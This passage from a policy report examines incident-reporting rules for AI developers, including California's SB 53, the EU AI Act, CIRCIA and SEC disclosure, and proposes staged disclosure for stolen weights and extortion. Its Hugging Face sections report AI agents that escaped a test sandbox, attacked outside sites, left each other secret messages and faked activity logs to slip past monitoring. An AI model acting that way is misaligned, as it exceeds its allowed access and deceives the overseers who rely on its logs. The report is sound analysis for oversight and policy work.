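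Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. A thief could steal weights in March and use them to hurt people in December, and the developer would have nothing to report until it connected the harm to the theft. It might never do so, because the thief would be running the model on other machines.

The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to explain how an intruder got in, so even a leaked report might not help another attacker much.

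California's legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. State officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to the developer's cybersecurity. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the reports without company names. Readers may still be able to guess which company a summary describes, because so few build frontier models.

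A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but the law sets no such penalty for them.

The maximum penalty is small for a leading AI company, but keeping reports confidential may make it more effective. In Laube and Böhme's model, if the fine is $1 million and a confidential report would cost a firm $200,000, the firm reports when the chance of an audit is at least 17%. If the report were public and cost $9 million in lost business and lawsuits, the chance would have to be at least 90%.

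SB 53 also limits what a developer can say after a theft that it doesn't have to report. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights, and they must not make materially false statements about whether they are following it. A developer that lost weights because it ignored its framework could stay silent, but it would break the law if it claimed to have followed the framework.

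An employee could also tell the state attorney general, even when the company has no duty to report. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from such a risk. The employment part of the law defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include thefts of weights that cause property damage or loss. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

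### New York and the European Union

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report a theft of model weights if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar provision. Amendments in 2026 brought the RAISE Act much closer to SB 53, including its narrower rule on stolen weights, but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

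The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of weights doesn't obviously fit that definition, since the developer still has its own copy. But the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories commit to sending a first report of such a breach within five days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption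 of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Meta would still have to comply with the Act, but it could more easily argue that a theft with no further harm isn't a serious incident. The Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information and trade secrets, so the public wouldn't normally see these reports.

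### Critical infrastructure

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, in 2022. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They must report ransom payments within 24 hours of paying.

These duties do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The draft would cover most larger companies in the listed sectors, so it would probably cover a leading AI developer as an information technology company. A theft of model weights should count as a substantial incident, because the draft's definition includes a substantial loss of confidentiality.

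CIRCIA exempts the reports from federal freedom-of-information requests. It also bars regulators from taking enforcement action against a company based solely on its report. SB 53 has no equivalent protection, so a developer might be more open with CISA than with California.

### Listed companies

Item 1.05 is the only one of these rules designed to inform the public. It has applied to Anthropic since the company listed its shares in November 2026, and it already applied to the owners of other leading developers, such as Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*, a company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material incident, and its actual or likely material impact.

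The deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, which may be days or weeks after it discovers the breach. The rule requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay and to consider possible damage to their reputation, competitiveness and customer relationships, as well as the direct financial cost.

The rule does not specifically mention model weights. If a company that mainly sells access to its models had the weights of its best one stolen, its investors would probably care a great deal, but the same theft might not be material for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. The danger posed by a stolen model matters under the rule only to the extent that it might cost shareholders money.

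### A theft of weights under each rule

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a publicly listed AI developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt, the intruder took no personal data, and nobody has demanded a ransom.

The developer doesn't have to report the theft to California, because the theft hasn't caused death or injury. New York's definition is narrower, so the developer doesn't have to report it there either. Breach notification laws also don't apply.

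If CISA's final rule is in effect by then and covers the developer, the developer has to report the incident to CISA by Thursday, March 4. If the developer has signed the EU's code, it also has to report the incident to the AI Office by Saturday, March 6. Neither report is public.

The developer's executives then spend several days working out how the theft affects the business. On Wednesday, March 10, they decide the theft is material. The company must file a Form 8-K by Tuesday, March 16, and the public learns of the theft 15 days after the company did.

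The US attorney general could delay the filing by finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days and can be extended by another 30, then by 60 more in extraordinary cases involving national security. The public might therefore not learn of the theft until mid-July. A foreign government's theft of frontier weights seems likely to qualify.

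If the developer were private, it would owe CISA and the AI Office the same reports, but nothing would require it to tell the public. If it also hadn't signed the EU's code and CISA's rule didn't cover it, it might not have to tell anyone. These rules therefore do little to help outsiders count thefts of weights or find out whether developers that disclosed them suffered more attacks afterwards.

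None of these rules requires the developer to warn other AI companies, even if the intruder used a weakness that those companies also have. A government office that received the report might warn them, but the developer could do so sooner.

### Whether fast filing helps attackers

Critics of the SEC's rule objected that it would make companies announce incidents before finishing their repairs. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first 26 companies to file under Item 1.05, found a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and disclosing it, with nearly half filing within four. Most breach notices take much longer, commonly months.

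The SEC answered the criticism by limiting the technical detail it asks for. A company doesn't have to give specific information about its planned response, security systems or possible weaknesses if doing so would hinder its response or repairs. A company can also delay disclosure on national security or public safety grounds, but only if the attorney general decides the delay is justified, so its own fear of another attack isn't enough.

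A 2024 data theft from AT&T, the American telephone company, shows how these protections worked in practice. The company learned in April that hackers had copied call and text records. The Justice Department twice approved a delay in disclosure, and AT&T filed on July 12, about 12 weeks after it learned of the theft. Two weeks later, according to Debevoise, SEC staff asked the company to add more detail, including "the methods used by the hackers".

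That request is hard to reconcile with the SEC's assurance that companies can withhold technical details. The risk may have been small by then, since AT&T had already had three months to repair its systems. But a company that expects such questions might reasonably worry about how much it will eventually have to reveal.

Attackers seem more likely to learn from the filings how much damage an attack did than how to carry one out. Of the first 26 companies, 65% disclosed that the incident had disrupted their operations, and 77% disclosed that someone had accessed or taken data. An extortionist could use information about disruption to decide how large a ransom to demand. But only nine of the 26 companies ever reported a material impact, so attackers could conclude from most of the filings that the attack had achieved little. No company disclosed paying a ransom, although one mentioned that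 it might.

Early filings can also be wrong. Half of the companies later amended theirs, and one that had blamed a foreign government later blamed a criminal group instead. A company can correct an honest mistake, but the SEC has punished companies for misleading statements. Flagstar, an American bank, said in January 2021 that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. The SEC found that Flagstar had learned the day before that attackers had taken customer information, and in 2024 the bank agreed to pay $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

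### What companies have filed

Debevoise keeps a tracker of these disclosures. According to ComplianceHub, a compliance website, the tracker listed 29 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by May 21, 2026. Another section of the form, Item 8.01, lets companies report incidents voluntarily, and 50 had used it. Five companies appeared in both groups, so the total was 74 in almost two and a half years.

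Mandatory filings have become much rarer. Debevoise had counted 26 companies by February 2025, and only three more were added in the next 15 months. Much of the change probably happened because an SEC official asked companies in May 2024 not to use Item 1.05 for incidents that they hadn't found to be material. Before that, 17 companies had filed under Item 1.05, and six had filed under Item 8.01 during 2024. Over the rest of the year, nine companies filed under Item 1.05 and 28 under Item 8.01.

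Companies later judged few of the voluntarily disclosed incidents to be material. ComplianceHub suggests that the incidents may have been minor, or that companies may be using their discretion to avoid calling them material. By May 2026 the SEC hadn't brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, so companies have had little reason to fear getting the decision wrong. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had also voted against the rule.

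No study seems to have tested whether companies suffer more attacks after filing, and 74 companies may be too few to tell. At the average rate Buckman, Hashim and colleagues found for firms after a first breach, the 74 companies would have between two and three more breaches in the following year. If filing doubled the risk, they would have about five. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

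Comparing the 29 mandatory filers with the voluntary ones wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the mandatory filers had more serious incidents or filed before the SEC's advice, so the two groups differ in more than the type of filing. Neither group includes companies that didn't disclose their incidents.

### An extortion group's complaint to the regulator

Disclosure rules can give extortionists a new way to threaten victims. In November 2023, ALPHV, the group that later attacked Change Healthcare, broke into MeridianLink, an American lending-software company. When MeridianLink didn't pay, ALPHV filed a complaint with the SEC accusing the company of missing the four-day disclosure deadline, and published a screenshot of the complaint.

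The complaint had no legal basis, because companies didn't have to comply with Item 1.05 until December 18. Even after that date, the time limit would have started only when MeridianLink decided the incident was material. MeridianLink said that it had found no evidence of access to its main production systems and that the disruption had been minimal.

The same tactic could work better now that the rule is in force. A company hiding a material incident risks a fine as well as the publication of its data, so it may be more willing to pay for silence. This would raise *q*, the chance that the victim pays, in the extortionist's calculation. But the rule could make a company that has already filed a worse target, because the extortionist can't threaten to report it for failing to file, and it has less reason to pay for secrecy.

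Paying a ransom doesn't remove a company's duty to disclose. SEC staff said in 2024 that even if a company has paid and the attack has ended, it still has to decide whether the incident was material. If companies follow that guidance, an attacker can't credibly promise them complete secrecy in return for payment.

### Laws on ransom payments

Other governments require companies to report ransom payments. Since May 30, 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it or learning that someone made it for them. A large AI developer that does business in Australia could easily exceed that turnover. The reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The law limits how the government can use them and doesn't make them public.

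In 2025 the British government proposed banning public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Other organisations would have to tell the government before paying, so that it could advise them and block payments to groups under sanctions. The government also planned to require victims to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours, whether or not they intended to pay.

An AI developer outside Britain's critical infrastructure could still pay a ransom under these proposals, but it would have to notify the government first. That would take time and involve the authorities while the attackers were still waiting for an answer, which might lower *q* and raise *c*, the cost attackers expect to bear.

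A company can report a ransom payment confidentially without revealing it to other criminals. These reports also give governments information that victims rarely publish, and with enough of them, researchers could test whether companies that pay in secret suffer more attacks.

### The Hugging Face incident under California's law

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of SB 53, and the law didn't require OpenAI to report it. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

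The law's provision on deceptive models more plausibly applies to this incident. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test measured how well the models could hack, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it does. An independent report later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

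That report came out in late August, after Snow had given the state's view. The incident might still fall outside the law, because the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did. A company that decides for itself whether to report has a strong incentive to choose the narrower reading.

The independent report's investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation and agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. Mission Local also describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI hadn't disclosed. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

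California has since moved to tighten its rules. OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, the governor's office announced its next steps towards mandatory standards.

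### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing of its models. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and then obstructed the state's investigation. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the state is not relying mainly on a claim that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

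According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

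California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this description of its conduct. A spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

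The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It is also asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be only $200,000 for each organisation. The state could argue for a much higher count, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation.

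OpenAI gave the figure of over 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, and the public learned it from the lawsuit. A company that reports to a government in confidence can't assume the information will stay private, particularly if the same office can sue it. Other developers might respond by telling officials as little as the law allows. But the lawsuit makes withholding information riskier, since OpenAI's alleged lack of openness is a large part of the case against it.

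## Proposals for what AI developers should disclose, to whom and when

Reporting laws do not cover many of the incidents that matter most to AI developers, so developers often decide for themselves whom to tell. Some people want them to tell the public quickly. Others prefer confidential reports to a government, warnings shared among developers, or silence when a hostile state might benefit from the news.

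### What developers have promised

OpenAI's most specific promises concern its own models' behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on September 16, 2026, covers cases in which its models do something unexpected or concerning. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other companies will take longer.

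Deadlines like these help only once somebody notices a problem. OpenAI published six incidents with the framework and says it observed them in the previous six months, but according to Fried and Sabin, the earliest happened in October. If both are right, that incident went unnoticed for months.

OpenAI has set itself a deadline for publishing some cases of a model hiding its mistakes, but it has promised less about break-ins by outsiders. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff check whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable", and they send reportable incidents to the "appropriate authorities". In the framework's section on external reporting, OpenAI does not promise to tell the public about incidents, including the theft of a model.

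On November 9, 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The more detailed wording is weaker, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies and governments, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A theft of model weights would surely count as a serious incident, but a company that didn't report one wouldn't clearly be breaking its commitment.

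The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. A Canadian list had six countries and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, and the Call is still open to new signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power.

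### Telling the public quickly

The table compares the likely effects of the four approaches.

| Approach | Attackers' response | What other defenders learn | Customer protection | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt public disclosure | Can alert an intruder who is still inside; little sign of a surge in attacks by others | That an attack happened, usually with few details | Good, if the notice tells customers what to do | Strong |
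| Confidential reports to government | Little, unless a report leaks | Whatever officials pass on | None, unless the company also tells customers | Officials can act, but voters can't judge the company |
| Sharing among developers | Little, if the group is small | Enough to search their own systems | Indirect | Very little |
| Secrecy | Other attackers learn nothing | Nothing | None | None |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's models within days. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face afterwards argued, in a statement published by OpenAI (2026), that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

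Others wanted more disclosure so that they could judge OpenAI's conduct. Three days after the company's first statement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Even after OpenAI's technical report, the Office of Congressman Casar called the company's answers insufficient in a follow-up letter and complained that it hadn't released the logs he had requested.

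Outside pressure seems to affect what companies disclose. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then confirmed the incident and promised the reporting framework it published in September.

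Announcing an intrusion too early can prompt the intruder to hurry. The announcement may also be wrong, and Fireworks' first notice misstated how far its intruder had got. Supporters of prompt disclosure can reply that an early notice needn't contain much. OpenAI's misalignment framework, for example, allows a first notice before an investigation ends and lets the company hold back details for security reasons. Holding back details addresses the worry about teaching attackers a method, but it doesn't help when an intruder is still inside, because even a one-line notice reveals that the company has detected something.

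### Telling the government in confidence

Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, want the US government to name AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA, its cybersecurity agency, in charge. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that developers could then receive federal help, often free, including incident response and intelligence about current threats. That help would give companies a reason to report incidents, one that Laube and Böhme's model does not include. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, which would pool intelligence about such threats.

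Officials may not be ready to use developers' incident reports. The White House's AI task force discussed standards for them on November 12 but adopted none, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force doesn't include CISA, and experts told Geller that it could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that any attempt to choose a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

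Companies may also fear that officials will use their reports against them or make them public, as happened in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, asked for clear guidance on when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

Legal protection like CIRCIA's can ease much of this fear. But officials might then learn of serious negligence and be unable to punish it without other evidence. Doubt about whether officials would do anything useful is harder to address. The Forum's slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

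### Sharing among developers

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, dangerous capabilities and threats. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and members can tell each other who the likely attackers are, what methods they use and what technical signs indicate their presence. The Forum says this has helped members improve their security, but the update gives no figures and doesn't describe any attack that the sharing stopped.

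Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions, because the participants already trust each other. Those channels include information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in the same industry exchange warnings. He also wants the channels to focus on information companies can act on, so that important warnings don't get lost among minor ones.

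Six large companies that expect to deal with each other for years should, by Naghizadeh and Liu's reasoning, be well placed to share information. But many of the companies where recent attacks began, including Mercor, Fireworks and Mixpanel, aren't in the group. The agreement also covers only threats "unique to frontier AI", which might not include a stolen password at a cloud provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as "narrowly scoped".

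In response, the Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. That would help smaller developers first and suppliers later, if at all. Established industry centres could reach suppliers sooner.

Legal protection for this kind of sharing in the United States may also end soon. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they exchange information about threats, is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Industry groups want Congress to extend the protection to 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. If the law lapses, company lawyers will have another reason to advise against sharing.

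### Secrecy towards hostile states

No leading developer seems to have published a general argument for secrecy, but several institutions accept some of the reasons for it. The Forum plans to share some tools only privately because it considers them too sensitive to release. Similar concerns underlie California's confidential reports and the disclosure delays allowed for listed companies.

A foreign intelligence service could learn from a public account of a theft which of its methods the victim had noticed, and a second government could learn that the developer's defences had failed. But the government behind the theft already knows how it got in, so withholding that information mainly keeps it from other developers, which the same government may attack next.

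There is good reason to delay a public announcement, because the thief may not know that anyone has noticed, which gives investigators time to watch and trace the intrusion. This doesn't justify keeping the government uninformed. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about its 2023 breach, according to The Blaze's summary of a *New York Times* report. A company can't reliably judge alone whether a government is involved in an intrusion, because intelligence agencies may know things about the intruder that it doesn't.

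### Telling different people at different times

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by disclosing in stages. It would first tell the authorities and affected parties, and then give other developers enough detail to defend themselves. It would tell the public once the intruder no longer had access, and publish technical details after repairs. No study seems to have tested this sequence as a whole.

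Cases of stolen credentials provide the best evidence for telling affected parties first, because customers can replace the credentials once they know. Fireworks' warning reached Uber only after the theft. The case for telling the authorities equally early relies more on judgement, because there is little evidence about how much their help reduces later attacks. Companies must also judge how certain to be before they warn anyone, but replacing a key unnecessarily usually does much less harm than a theft.

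The evidence for warning other developers is mixed. Pauley and colleagues' results support early private warnings, but the reports to French maritime organisations made no measurable difference. A developer that sends a warning should therefore name a contact, explain what to search for and follow up. Recipients will usually need only technical signs of the intruder, not a working copy of the attack.

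The studies of breach notification laws show no clear surge in attacks, which supports telling the public eventually. The case for waiting until the intruder is out rests on a judgement about how intruders are likely to react. The wait needs a time limit, because a company can always say it isn't yet sure the intruder is gone. Thirty days seems reasonable unless a public authority approves a longer delay. No study supports that exact number, though, and the law may require an earlier announcement.

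The proposal to withhold technical details until a flaw is fixed has the strongest support, which comes from research on software flaws. OpenAI partly followed this practice after the Hugging Face attack. It privately reported the flaw to the maker of Artifactory, the software its agents had exploited to reach the internet. Its first public statement described the software without naming it, and an update a week later gave the name. This fits OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, under which the company prefers private reports and avoids public bug trackers by default.

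OpenAI's full technical report, which disclosed the warning signs the company had missed, came 36 days after the first statement. That information would have been of little use to an attacker. A company may need time to establish what happened, but it shouldn't delay disclosing its own mistakes until repairs are finished, as it must with some technical details.

Logs are a harder case because they can show both a company's mistakes and a working method of attack. Independent investigators can examine them without publishing them, as METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, did for OpenAI. This gives the public some assurance, but less than publication would, particularly if the company limits what the investigators may examine. Even after all the reports came out, Forlini (2026) wrote about what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on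 rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### Three invented incidents

The right order and timing depend on the incident. The times below are judgements, counted from the day the company discovers the incident.

| Who or what | Extortion over customer data | Intruder still inside | Completed theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or security agencies | Day 1 | Day 1, through a separate channel | Day 1 |
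| Affected customers | Days 1 to 3 | Immediately if the intruder may hold their keys | Usually none |
| Other developers | Within a week | Days 1 to 3, a few trusted people | Days 1 to 3 |
| The public | Same day as customers | After removal, or by day 30 | By day 30, unless a public authority approves a delay |
| Technical details | After repair | After repair | General lessons after repair, storage details perhaps never |

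In the extortion case, a criminal emails an AI developer samples of conversations from 40,000 customers and demands $2 million within five days. The developer finds that the criminal used a support contractor's account, and closes it. The developer then has little reason to delay telling the public, because the criminal no longer has access and a message to 40,000 customers would become public anyway.

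The developer should tell customers before the criminal's deadline if it can, so that the criminal can no longer demand payment for keeping the attack secret. It should also warn them that criminals may contact them directly, as happened to PowerSchool's school districts. The developer can wait a few days to tell other developers, except those that use the same contractor, which it should tell on the first day. In an extortion case, the public may therefore learn of the attack before most other developers do.

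A developer that finds an intruder in an engineer's account, and suspects the intruder has other ways in, should contact the authorities by phone or from clean machines, since the intruder may be reading its email. It would normally keep the news to a small group until it can close every route at once.

Investigating quietly before warning customers becomes risky if the intruder may hold their keys. Suppose that five days of quiet investigation would cut the chance of leaving a hidden way in from 40% to 10%. If there is a 10% chance each day that the intruder uses the customers' keys, the chance over five days is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Waiting makes the developer safer by shifting much of the risk to its customers. The developer should warn them immediately, even though the intruder may notice many customers replacing their keys at once. If no customer is at risk, the five days are probably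 worth it.

The third developer discovers that someone copied its best model's weights three weeks ago and left. There may be no customers to warn. The developer should first tell the government, which may be able to trace the thief and prepare for misuse of the model. It should tell other developers almost as soon, since the thief may want their weights too.

The public needs different information about stolen weights than about stolen customer data. If the model is good at hacking, hospitals and power companies need to know that someone may be running it without safeguards. The developer should describe what the model can do and admit that it can't confirm the deletion of every copy. It should leave out how it stores its weights, since only it can fix weaknesses in that storage. If a hostile state is responsible, it may be sensible to delay disclosure to protect the investigation. The developer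 shouldn't make that decision alone, because it has its own reasons to prefer silence, so a public authority should approve the delay and set an end date.

### Announcing a refusal to pay

There seem to be no studies of companies that publicly promise never to pay ransoms. Judging by the kidnapping research, the benefit of such a promise is probably modest. A broad promise could also be hard to keep if an attack locked systems that people's safety depended on.

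It seems better for a developer to announce a narrower promise that it will never pay anyone to delete stolen weights or data, or to keep a theft quiet. It loses little by refusing, because it can't verify deletion, and announcing the policy in advance spares executives from having to decide under pressure.

A company's promise not to pay attackers would be more believable if it also promised to disclose any payment. Suppose that paying would save the company $3 million, but disclosing the payment would cost it $4 million in lost trust. Paying and disclosing it would then leave the company $1 million worse off. Without an outside check, the company could break both promises by paying secretly. An auditor or a legal duty to report payments confidentially would make that harder.

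### Disclosing a payment

A developer that has paid a ransom should tell the authorities immediately, whether or not the law requires it. The authorities may be able to trace the money, and a confidential report doesn't reveal to other attackers that the company is willing to pay.

Whether to disclose a payment publicly is harder to decide, because a known payment may attract other extortionists. But the payment may become known anyway, as it did in the Change Healthcare case. If the developer paid to have customers' data deleted, it should tell those customers that it paid and that the criminals may still have copies. Otherwise the customers might believe their data was deleted when it wasn't.

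An AI developer that has paid an extortionist doesn't have to publish the amount or the negotiations unless the law requires it, since other extortionists could use them to set their demands. A confidential report seems enough if only the company's own files were at stake and it had made no public promise. The company should never deny having paid, since the lie would give the extortionist new leverage.
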